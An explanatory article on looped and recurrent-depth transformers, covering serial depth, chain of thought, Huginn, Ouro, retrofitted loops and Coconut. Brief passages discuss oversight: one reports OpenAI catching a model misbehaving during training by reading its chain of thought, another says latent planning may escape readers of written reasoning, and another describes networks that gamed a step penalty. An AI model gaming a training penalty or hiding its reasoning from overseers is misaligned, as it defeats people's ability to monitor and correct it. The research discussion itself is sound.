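# Looped and recurrent-depth transformers: reasoning in latent space at test time

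## Why does a standard transformer have a limited number of steps to think with?

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, is a neural network that applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token, a short piece of text. The standard transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies nearly every large language model, runs each of its layers once per token. Looping adds steps of computation without adding weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have tried the idea since the Universal Transformer of 2018, mostly in small models. In November 2026, two companies announced larger looped models. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, describes how the Chinese company Z.ai converted an existing model into a looped one. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Thinking Machines Lab on Inkling 2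 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token.

These companies are trying to get around a limit built into the standard transformer, and explaining where it comes from requires a few terms.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from the vectors at earlier positions to the vector at each position, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the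 vocabulary and picks one. The full computation from embeddings to probabilities is called a forward pass.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write the work of a layer in two lines. If *h* stands for the hidden states that enter the layer, then

*a* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*(next) = *a* + FeedForward(*a*)

The second line depends on the result of the first, and the next layer depends on the results of both. With L layers, the two steps run exactly L times, whether the question is about the capital of France or the outcome of a chess endgame.

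The model stores what attention needs from earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which serves as its memory of them, so it does not recompute those positions for each new token. The cache holds a lot of information, but it does not get around the limit, because each layer has its own part of the cache. Attention in layer 10 reads what earlier positions stored for layer 10, and cannot reach what layer 50 computed there. Within the network, information can move to later tokens or later layers, but never back to earlier layers.

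### Serial depth and total computation

Serial depth is the number of computation steps that must happen one after another, however much the machine does in parallel at each step. Total computation counts all the work, so two problems can need the same total computation but different serial depths. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles, in which many blanks can be filled independently, may take as much total work as one hard puzzle in which each blank depends on the others. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles but barely help with the hard one.

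A wider transformer, with longer vectors and larger weight matrices, resembles the room with extra processors. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this by counting elementary operations, each of which combines two values into one. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, their estimate of the longest chain of such operations is roughly

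L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

The formula contains logarithms because a machine can add n numbers in about log₂ n rounds, by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. For a model with 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 8,600 steps. Doubling the vector length makes each weight matrix about four times as large but raises the count only to 9,000, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 17,200.

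Developers have mostly scaled transformers in ways other than adding depth. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate that frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020, while parameters and training data have grown by orders of magnitude. This estimate is uncertain because companies seldom publish the layer counts of their closed models, and Vegesna and Dahal work at a laboratory that wants to build much deeper networks. But Sheffield and colleagues also find that depth has grown slowly in models with public weights. The layer count is also only an upper limit on the number of useful steps, because the later layers of very deep standard transformers tend towards doing nothing. Vegesna and Dahal reduce this problem by feeding the output of an earlier block back in at intervals.

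### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose a prompt lists numbered slots, each holding the number of an earlier slot. Slot 9 holds 7, slot 7 holds 4, slot 4 holds 3, and slot 3 holds 1. The task is to start at slot 9 and follow k pointers. For k = 4, the answer is 1. The obvious method takes four lookups in order, because each lookup gives the slot to open next.

A transformer can use attention to look up information. For example, a position whose hidden state encodes "go to 7" can retrieve the contents of slot 7. All lookups in a layer run in parallel on the hidden states from the layer below, so the result of one lookup can direct another only in a later layer. A model that uses one layer for each step in a chain of lookups can complete at most L steps with L layers, and making the layers wider does not raise this limit.

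A faster method has every slot do a lookup at once, using parallelism that the obvious method leaves idle. After one round, slot 9 holds 4 (by way of 7) and slot 4 holds 1 (by way of 3), so each slot stores the place two hops away. In the second round, slot 9 reads slot 4 and gets 1, which makes four hops in two rounds. A third round would cover eight. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version of the task in which a string of letters encodes the pointers, and proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops (the brackets mean rounding down). They also trained small transformers of two to six layers on chains of up to 16 hops. Four layers handled 4 hops, five handled 8, and six handled 16, which matches the formula. The attention patterns in the trained models looked much like those of the doubling method.

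So a transformer doesn't always need a layer for each step of the obvious procedure, but a shortcut isn't always available. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models to answer questions that chain two, three or four relations together, without writing out the intermediate steps. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the training data they needed grew exponentially. Doubling works when the whole table of pointers is in the prompt, with a position free to work on each entry. A model that has to chain together facts from its own weights doesn't have a position for each fact, which may explain part of the difference. Yao and colleagues prove that depth must grow with the number of hops for restricted patterns of attention, but they leave the general case open. For some other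 problems, complexity theorists believe that no shallow shortcut exists.

### Writing the steps down

Current models get past the limit with chain of thought, in which a model writes its intermediate reasoning as tokens and then reads them back as input. The model following pointers can write "7", and on the next forward pass that 7 enters the bottom of the stack as an embedding, with all L layers still ahead of it. The model then writes "4", and continues until it reaches the answer. This amounts to recurrence through text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, stress that writing tokens and reading them back is the only route from later layers to earlier ones in a standard transformer.

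According to Li and colleagues, writing out intermediate steps raises the number of serial computations available to a transformer from a constant fixed by its depth to T, the number of steps it writes. They tested this on four kinds of problem, using small transformers trained on synthetic data. Modular addition, which parallelises well, needed no written steps, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form, working out whether a sum is odd or even. The other three problems were composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a logic circuit. On these, models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote their steps needed only a few layers to succeed.

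*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments in which the written tokens stored intermediate values much as a program's variables do, though only on two synthetic tasks and with one model of 1.5 billion parameters. Extra tokens can also help without storing such values. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes transformers that learned to use a row of meaningless dots in place of written reasoning, which improved their results on certain parallelisable problems. Each dot gives the network another position to compute at, and so more total computation, but the path from the question to the answer is still L layers long. The path gets longer only when a token's content depends on the previous pass and the next pass uses that token.

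Writing out intermediate steps is slow because every token takes a full forward pass, and the passes have to run in order. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer that follows a chain of k pointers this way needs to write at least k tokens unless it is very wide, whereas a deeper model could follow the chain in one pass with about log₂ k layers.

The channel is also narrow. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 130,000 entries, or about 17 bits, which Vegesna and Dahal compare with a final hidden state of around 100,000 bits. The comparison is a little unfair to text, because the 100,000 bits measure the storage the vector occupies, and nobody has shown that a model fills it with useful content. Later tokens can also still consult the key-value cache. But anything the last layers worked out that the first layers now need must pass through the 17 bits. A model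 with five possibilities still open halfway through a problem must either spell them out over many tokens or commit to one.

The narrowness of the chain of thought benefits people because they can read what passes through it. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to notes a model writes to itself, and recounts how OpenAI caught a model misbehaving during training by reading those notes.

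### Running the layers again

Alternatively, a model can send information back to earlier layers without turning it into a token. A looped transformer does this within a single prediction by passing the hidden states that leave a block of layers through the same block again. Other designs feed the final hidden state back in as the next input after the forward pass ends, in place of a written token. This vector is called a continuous thought. Latent reasoning is intermediate computation of either kind, carried in hidden vectors instead of text.

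The two routes add very different amounts of depth. According to Maier, GLM-5.4 runs its first 26 layers once, layers 27 to 54 twice, and its last 24 layers once. It stores 78 layers but has an effective depth of 106, the number of layer applications a token goes through. A hundred continuous thoughts in a 78-layer model would chain together 7,800 layer applications. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a developer could also use a loop to save weights rather than add depth, by replacing a 120-layer network with 60 layers run twice, which gives the same depth with about half the weights.

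This is one reason the argument over OpenAI's Astra model centered on the depth of its computation. After *The Information* reported in September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the recurrence.

### Search and heuristics

More steps make more elaborate procedures possible, but they do not determine which procedure a network learns. A network trained to find the way out of mazes might extend several routes from the entrance, discard those that hit a dead end, and take the shortest of the rest. This is learned search, or explicit planning, in which the network generates options, evaluates them and chooses by the result. Alternatively, after seeing many mazes, the network might learn a heuristic, a direct mapping from situation to answer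 that compares no options, so that a certain arrangement of walls triggers "turn left". The two procedures may give identical answers on mazes like those in training, but they are likely to give different answers when the exit is in an unusual corner.

Depth and search are different things. Following a chain of pointers takes many dependent steps but compares no alternatives, while a search over five short routes could in principle run in parallel in a few layers. Searching far ahead usually does need depth, because it means working out the consequences of one move before considering the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a classic result on planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions over time under uncertainty. If a widely held conjecture is right, low-depth circuits cannot solve that problem in general, and they infer that a network of limited depth would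 struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models learn both quick, shallow routines and slower, more general ones, and fall back on the shallow ones when the computation budget is small. The slower routines need not be searches, however.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, care about the distinction between search and heuristics because a network that searches must have some standard for ranking its options, and training may give it one that nobody intended. Such a network could competently pursue the wrong aim in situations it never met in training, where a bundle of heuristics would more likely just fail. One reason to think this unlikely is that limits and penalties on computation favour heuristics over search, which takes more computation, but looping relaxes some of those limits.

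How much looping relaxes these limits depends on more than the architecture. It depends on whether developers can keep a network stable while training it through many repetitions of the same layers, which problems the extra steps make solvable, and whether trained models use those steps to compare options or to run longer heuristics. It also depends on whether a model trained with a few loops solves harder problems when it runs for many, and whether the improvement is worth the computation. If planning does become common inside these networks, it is far from obvious that anyone reading their written reasoning would see it.

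## How does a looped language model work, and how is it trained?

Neural networks that take a variable number of steps before answering are older than the transformer. Recurrent networks read inputs one at a time and carry a state from each to the next. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let such a network update its state several times on the same input before producing an output. After each update, a small halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. The final output is an average over all the steps, weighted by the halting numbers, except that the last step gets whatever weight is left. Because this average changes smoothly with the halting numbers, ordinary training can tune the halting unit along with the rest of the network.

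Without some limit, a network like this runs for as long as it can, since it makes no errors until it answers. Graves therefore charged for time. Training pushes down a quantity known as the loss, which normally measures only prediction error, and Graves added a second term:

loss = prediction error + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost is roughly the number of steps, and τ is the penalty per step. The results depended heavily on τ, and Graves had no good way to choose it. In one experiment, the network had to determine whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones contained an odd number of ones. Without extra steps, it got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra steps and τ at 0.03 or below, the average error fell under 5%.

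Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to avoid the penalty. They set the first halting number just below the threshold, which kept the expected number of steps close to one, and then kept running with little added penalty. The last step had very little weight in the average, but the networks produced such enormous values there that it dominated anyway.

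*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought looping and halting to the transformer. It replaced the stack of different layers with a single block applied repeatedly to all positions in parallel. At each step the model adds a code for the position and the step number. Every position has its own halting unit, and once a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged until the others finish. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, a standard transformer trained on all the tasks together had an average error of 22.1%. The Universal Transformer reduced this to 0.47%, or 0.29% with halting. The version with halting took more steps when a question depended on more facts from the story: 2.3 on average for one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. But halting made machine translation slightly worse.

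### Huginn's three parts

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the first looped language model of any size, Huginn. It has 3.5 billion parameters (weights), and they trained it on about 800 billion tokens. Unlike the Universal Transformer, Huginn loops only its middle. Two entry layers, the prelude P, turn the tokens x into vectors e. Four shared layers, the core R, then update a hidden state s as many times as the user likes. Two exit layers, the coda C, turn the final state into probabilities p for the next token. With r loops, the whole computation is

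e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ₊₁ = R(e, sᵢ), repeated r times

p = C(sᵣ)

A token therefore goes through 2 + 4r + 2 layer applications. That is 8 for one loop, which equals the number of layers the model stores, and 132 for 32 loops, which is more than most standard language models use. Geiping and colleagues kept the entry and exit layers out of the loop because earlier studies of standard transformers had found that the first and last layers have distinct functions, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable.

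The core receives e at every loop, a technique called input injection, along with the state from the previous loop. In Huginn, the core first joins the two vectors, each 5,280 numbers long, end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix that reduces it to 5,280 numbers. An old method for finding the square root of a number *a* shows why the input is needed at every loop. The method starts from any positive guess g and repeatedly replaces it with (g + *a*/g)/2. Because every step uses *a*, the guesses approach √*a* wherever they start. √*a* is a fixed point of the procedure, meaning that another step leaves it unchanged. If *a* only entered through the starting guess, the answer would depend on where the procedure began.

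The random starting state serves the same purpose. A model that starts from a different state each time should learn to reach the same end state from all of them. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the core the current loop number, as the Universal Transformer does, but those models couldn't run for more loops than they had trained with.

### Training with a random number of loops

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token, then using backpropagation, which works backwards through the computation to find how each weight contributed to the error. The result is the gradient, which the training program uses to determine which way to adjust each weight. For a looped model, developers also have to decide how many loops to run and how many of them to backpropagate through.

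Huginn's training draws a random number of loops for each small batch of text. The average is about 32, but most draws are lower and a few are much higher. This teaches the model to make usable predictions at many loop counts, so users can later choose how much computation to use.

Backpropagation covers only the last 8 loops. It has to store the intermediate results of every loop it covers, so this cap stops training memory from growing with the number of loops and makes the occasional very long run feasible. The entry layers still learn, because their output e enters the core at each of those 8 loops.

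Ignoring the earlier loops sounds like a serious loss. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, explain why it often isn't. Suppose the state has come close to a fixed point. Let B be the direct effect of a small change in the weights on the output of one loop, and J the factor by which a loop multiplies a small change in the state it receives. (Strictly, both are matrices.) The weights act in every loop, so their full effect on the final state is

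B + JB + J²B + J³B + …

where each further term comes from one loop earlier. If J shrinks changes, the early loops hardly matter, and stopping after b terms leaves out a fraction of about Jᵇ. When each loop halves a change, covering 8 loops misses 0.4% of the total. When each loop only shrinks it to 0.8 of its size, 8 loops miss 17%.

Real models can lose much more than this. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026) reports the losses for a small model of Huang and colleagues' design running five loops. Backpropagating through only the last loop lost 77% of the gradient, through the last two 60%, and through the last four 30%. But in Huang and colleagues' tests with 400-million-parameter models and random loop counts, backpropagating through at least four loops gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1% of full backpropagation.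 Apparently, a truncated gradient can miss a large part of the full gradient and still train the model well. Truncation may even help, since it pushed their models towards fixed points, where further loops do little damage.

Huginn's first two training attempts failed in ways that hadn't shown up in smaller tests. In the first, each pass through the core made the tokens' hidden states more alike, until they were all the same. The second attempt recovered from this, but the core learned to ignore the state it received, so 32 loops predicted no better than one. The third succeeded after Geiping and colleagues changed where the layers rescale their vectors and made the weight updates much smaller.

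The finished model did better with more loops, though the rate of improvement varied by test. ARC-Easy and SciQ contain school-level science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. Guessing scores 25% on ARC-Easy and MMLU.

| Loops | Layer applications | ARC-Easy | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
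| 16 | 68 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Huginn scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% with 32, writing out its reasoning in both cases. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin with the same layers and data but only one pass through the core. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, the twin scored 1.8% on GSM8K and Huginn scored 9.0%. This is good evidence that looping helps, although the twin used far less computation. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training a standard model with 32 billion parameters, but Huginn performed roughly as well as OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Its developers had a limited budget and used an untested mix of training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good a looped model could be.

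### Ouro and Nanbeige4.2: a few passes through every layer

Later in 2025, researchers at ByteDance and several universities introduced Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). Ouro, by contrast, has no separate entry or exit layers. The whole stack runs four times, and the output of the last layer goes straight back into the first, without input injection. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger one 48, so their effective depths are 96 and 192. Training began with eight loops, but the loss kept spiking, so the researchers cut the number to four.

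Ouro can make a prediction after any loop, and a small exit gate estimates whether it should stop there. After loop t, the gate outputs a probability λₜ of stopping, given that the model has got that far. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is then

pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the probabilities of stopping at loops one to four are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. In use, the model stops once the running total passes a threshold that the operator sets. With a threshold of 0.5, this example stops after the second loop, where the total is 0.6.

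The training loss averages the prediction losses of the four loops, weighted by these probabilities, and subtracts a bonus for spreading them out:

loss = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + p₄ℓ₄ − β × H(p)

Here ℓₜ is the prediction loss after loop t, and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal. Without the entropy bonus, the model would end up always running all four loops. Later loops usually predict a little better, so the gate shifts probability towards them. They then receive more of the training, improve further and gain still more probability. Graves's ponder cost solved a similar problem by adding a penalty for every step. Ouro's entropy bonus only keeps the gate from always choosing the same number of loops, without favouring fewer.

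In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and train only the gate, now weighing the benefit of each extra loop against the computation it requires. For each token, they measure how much another loop lowers the prediction loss. They train the gate to continue if the improvement is well above 0.005 and to stop if it is well below.

The smaller Ouro model scored 41.2%, 60.4%, 66.7% and 67.5% on MMLU with one, two, three and four loops, so most of the benefit came from the second loop. With four loops, the larger model beat Qwen3-8B, a standard model with about three times as many parameters, on several reasoning benchmarks, though it scored slightly lower on MMLU and GSM8K. The larger Ouro model needs less memory to store its weights than Qwen3-8B, but four passes through its 2.6 billion parameters take more arithmetic per token than one pass through 8 billion.

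Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its correct answers, went less well. Zhu and colleagues found that the fast text-generation software it relies on is built for every token to take the same amount of computation, but early stopping makes the amount vary. Training with all four loops ran smoothly but didn't improve the model. Huang and colleagues had better results in 2026 with their own 1.6-billion-parameter looped model, which ran a fixed six loops. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K from 40.6% to 63.2%. They could also halve the time needed to calculate each update, with a small loss in accuracy, by starting from the final hidden states saved while the model was answering. Near a fixed point, the final state is enough to estimate the gradient without running the loops again.

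In July 2026 the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 blocks twice, for an effective depth of 44. According to the developers' report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), they trained it from scratch on 28 trillion tokens, and more than two passes added little while making training slower and less stable. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 92.7% on GSM8K, against 85.9% for the company's previous 3-billion-parameter model. It also had more and better training data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from looping. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubles the peak memory that attention needs.

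### Deciding when to stop

Most later halting rules build on Graves's adaptive computation time. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) traces their development from that method through the Universal Transformer to PonderNet, a 2021 method that treats halting as probabilistic, as Ouro's gate does. Another family of rules needs no halting unit and stops the model when further loops no longer make a difference.

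Huginn can stop looping early without extra training. After each loop, the program compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those from the previous loop. If they differ by less than a small threshold, it stops and picks the token, although a prediction that has stopped changing may still be wrong. On MMLU questions, Huginn took on average 3.5 more loops for moral scenarios than for high school mathematics. Stopping early barely lowered its score on a standard conversation test, from 5.63 to 5.56.

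Early stopping also leaves gaps in the key-value cache. If one token stops after 5 loops and the next runs for 20, the first token has no cache entries for the second to attend to at loops 6 to 20. Huginn uses the first token's latest entry instead, which works because the same weights produced the entries at every loop.

Zhu and colleagues used MMLU to compare several rules for when Ouro should stop looping. At an average of 2.5 loops, the learned gate scored about 66% with its second stage of training and about 64% without it. A rule that stops when the hidden state changes by less than a set amount scored at most one or two points below the fully trained gate.

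The companies that released looped models in 2026 have mostly avoided the problem. Nanbeige4.2-3B, GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini all run the same number of loops for every token. A fixed number makes the amount of computation per token predictable and suits existing software, but it gives up the original attraction of looping, which was to use more computation on harder problems.

### Which parts of the design matter?

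Huginn and Ouro differ in too many ways for a comparison of their scores to show which differences matter. The companion study to Part II, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), changes one design into the other a step at a time. Every model stores 28 layers and 730 million parameters, trains on 336 billion tokens, and applies 112 layers to each token. The Ouro-style version runs all 28 layers four times. The Huginn-style versions run 8 entry layers once, 12 shared layers eight times, and 8 exit layers once. In the table, MATH500 tests competition maths, BBH tests difficult reasoning, and HumanEval+ tests programming.

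| Design | MATH500 | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop every layer | 20.8% | 55.0% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 29.9% |
| Loop only the middle | 32.8% | 62.0% | 48.3% | 47.3% | 28.7% |
| … and inject the input | 29.2% | 59.5% | 54.9% | 49.8% | 34.2% |
| … and start from random noise | 27.4% | 60.7% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 32.3% |

Looping only the middle layers gave the largest gains in maths, perhaps because having separate entry and exit layers lets the shared ones specialise in the steps that need repeating. Input injection helped on tasks where the model has to keep referring back to the prompt, such as writing a program to a specification, but it hurt in maths. Huang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a calculation needs to move away from the original question as results accumulate, and that injection keeps pulling it back. Random starting states brought no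 consistent benefit. They are supposed to help the model reach the same answer from different starts and run for more loops than in training, but the experiment didn't measure either.

Some of these differences are small. Injection lowered the MATH500 score by 3.6 points, or 18 questions out of 500, and Huang and colleagues haven't repeated the training runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. The 12-point gain from looping only the middle is harder to attribute to chance, and this design had an advantage on MATH500 at all four training lengths they tried. A standard model with 112 separate layers, and therefore four times as many parameters, still beat every looped version on all five tests.

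Injecting the input into each loop may matter more for stability than for scores at the trained depth. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compares eight released models and finds that added noise does not affect those that receive the input again in each loop, but damages the answers, language or safety training of those that only carry a state forward.

Part II refines injection. The state that returns to the core may already contain a component in the same direction as the injected input, which can strengthen or cancel the input when the core adds the two. Huang and colleagues remove this component before adding, so the input always arrives at the same strength. This lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with the best existing method, but at 1.6 billion parameters it made almost no difference to average benchmark scores.

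They also compared fixed and random loop counts with a third option, learning the distribution of loop counts during training. A model that always trains with five loops predicts best at five and much worse at other numbers. Drawing the count at random, as Huginn does, gives steady performance over a wide range but slightly worse predictions at five. The third method raises the probability of loop counts that produced good predictions, keeps the average near five, and adds an entropy term that stops the distribution from narrowing too far. The resulting model falls between the other two. When the 1.6-billion-parameter model kept only the last loop's part of the key-value cache to save memory, leaving out the entropy term in training cut its GSM8K score from 47.9% to 36.5%.

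### Adding loops to an existing model

Training a looped model from scratch is expensive, and developers already have many good standard models. They can convert one into a looped model because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, so later layers produce vectors in roughly the format that earlier layers take as input. A block can therefore run on its own output without producing nonsense.

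McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three pretrained models with about a billion parameters each into looped models. From the 22 layers of TinyLlama, they kept layers 1 to 4 as the prelude, 11 to 18 as the looped core and 19 to 22 as the coda, and dropped layers 5 to 10. As in Huginn, a new matrix combines the prelude's output with the state at each loop. They gradually raised the average number of loops during training, which took less computation to reach the same quality than starting at the full number.

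Removing layers damages a model, so the researchers first trained the converted TinyLlama on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text, a phase they call healing, and then on a mixture that included maths. With 32 loops, it scored 51.2% on GSM8K and 65.2% on ARC-Easy, compared with 45.2% and 62.5% for the original TinyLlama after the same two phases. Without healing, the looped model did just as well at maths, but its ARC-Easy score fell to 52.7%. The looped model needs more computation to process the same amount of text, but in separate experiments with maths data, converted models also outperformed the originals when both used the same amount of training computation.

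Nanbeige4.2's developers reported the opposite about conversion, finding that training with loops from the beginning worked significantly better. The two findings may be compatible because the training runs differed so much in length. McLeish and colleagues trained one model from pretrained weights and another from random weights, each on 120 billion tokens, and the pretrained start did far better. By extending the curves, they estimated that the random start would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. Nanbeige4.2 was trained on 28 trillion. Starting from pretrained weights could therefore help a lot on a university's budget but hurt on a company's, though the Nanbeige report gives no details of its comparison. Z.ai evidently thought conversion worthwhile for GLM-5.4, a much larger model.

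Conversion can also fail. *SanSi* (2026) describes a training recipe that worked well on Ouro, which already had loops. Ouro's accuracy rose from 58% after one loop to 72% after eight. The same recipe left SmolLM2-1.7B, a standard model, 24.9 points less accurate than a fine-tuned SmolLM2. In the looped model, all 24 layers ran eight times, and the final hidden state of each pass replaced the token embeddings in the next. This setup had neither separate entry layers nor input injection, which may be why it failed where McLeish and colleagues succeeded. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) had better results with standard models, reporting gains of 2.5 to 10 points on longer reasoning problems after adding loops to pretrained Qwen3 models. With a single pass, the same models did about as well as versions trained without loops, so the gains came from the extra passes.

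A more cautious method leaves the original model intact. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) split the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into 6 entry layers, 12 looped layers and 6 exit layers. With one loop, the new parts switch off and the computation is the same as before conversion. From the second loop on, a small connecting module mixes the entry layers' output back into the state. Shapiro trained the model on a task much like following pointers, in which each person in a list passes to another and the model must name the last person. Shapiro first graded every loop on whether it had reached the right person, and later graded only the final answer. Even then, the model kept taking one step per loop.

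Training all the looped layers, about 180 million parameters, produced 84.0% correct answers, while leaving the original weights unchanged and training only 6 million new ones produced 83.8%. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps scored 72%. These results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle, and Shapiro set the number of loops by hand to test the looping separately from the choice of when to stop. A later attempt to train the model to choose when to stop failed. The model could learn to run the rule backwards when trained on that alone, but every attempt to add the reverse rule to the finished model damaged either what it had already learned or its general abilities.

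## What other ways are there to iterate without writing tokens?

Huginn and Ouro repeat their layers at one position in the text and then move on. A network can also carry a hidden vector forward, so that each position starts from the result of the one before. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) does this with Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which gives a model extra positions to compute at before it answers. Two small puzzle-solving networks from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), hold a draft of the entire answer and repeatedly revise all of it.

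| Where the recurrence runs | What goes back in | What adds depth | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the layers at one position | The hidden state leaving the block | More loops | Huginn, Ouro |
| From one position to the next | A hidden vector from the previous position | More positions | Coconut |
| Over a whole draft answer | The draft and a working state | More revisions | HRM, TRM |

### Coconut

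Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. Each state fed back this way is called a continuous thought, and two special markers show where the continuous thoughts begin and end. The hidden state and the embedding have the same length, so the network needs no new layers. Hao and colleagues worked mostly with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 12 layers. Six continuous thoughts therefore add 72 layer applications before the model writes anything.

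Nobody knows what a good continuous thought looks like, so developers can't train a model on examples. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and remove the steps in stages. In one of their maths problems, the model must work out what a man pays each year to have his grass cut. The solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2 inches of growth, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 months between cuts, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 cuts a year, and 3 × $100 = $300. The model first learns to write all four. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the other three. Then four thoughts replace the first two steps, and six replace the first three. In the last stage, the model still has six thoughts but writes only the answer.

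The loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so training shapes the thoughts to help the model predict that text, and they don't have to reproduce the steps they replace. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when the model should stop thinking and start writing, but using a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

Coconut was tested on GSM8K and on two logic benchmarks with invented words, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle lists facts such as "every terpus is a brimpus" and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The model has to find a chain of facts that links Tom to one of the two. The facts form a network of about 23 names and 36 links, with many dead ends.

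| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the staged curriculum | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Staged curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Staged curriculum with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

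Coconut scored almost 9 points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, though it answered in 0.09 seconds on average instead of 0.26. On ProsQA it scored almost 20 points higher, but the last two rows of the table show that almost all of that gain came from the curriculum. Models with pause tokens did nearly as well there as Coconut, although a pause token is the same learned vector every time and so returns nothing from the last layer to the first. Removing the written steps and putting nothing in their place still gave 95.5%. These results make it hard to believe Hao and colleagues' explanation, which credits the gain to continuous thoughts that hold several branches of a search at once. GSM8K gives better evidence for the recurrence, since Coconut beat pause tokens there by 10 points.

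Coconut's advantage over answering directly shrank in larger models. On GSM8K, it raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 26.0% to 31.7%, but that of an 8-billion-parameter model only from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that models with more training on text are harder to switch to hidden vectors. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), increasing the number of thoughts from 6 to 21 left Coconut's score on grade-school maths at 32.7% and removed most of its speed advantage over written reasoning.

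### Do the continuous thoughts do any work?

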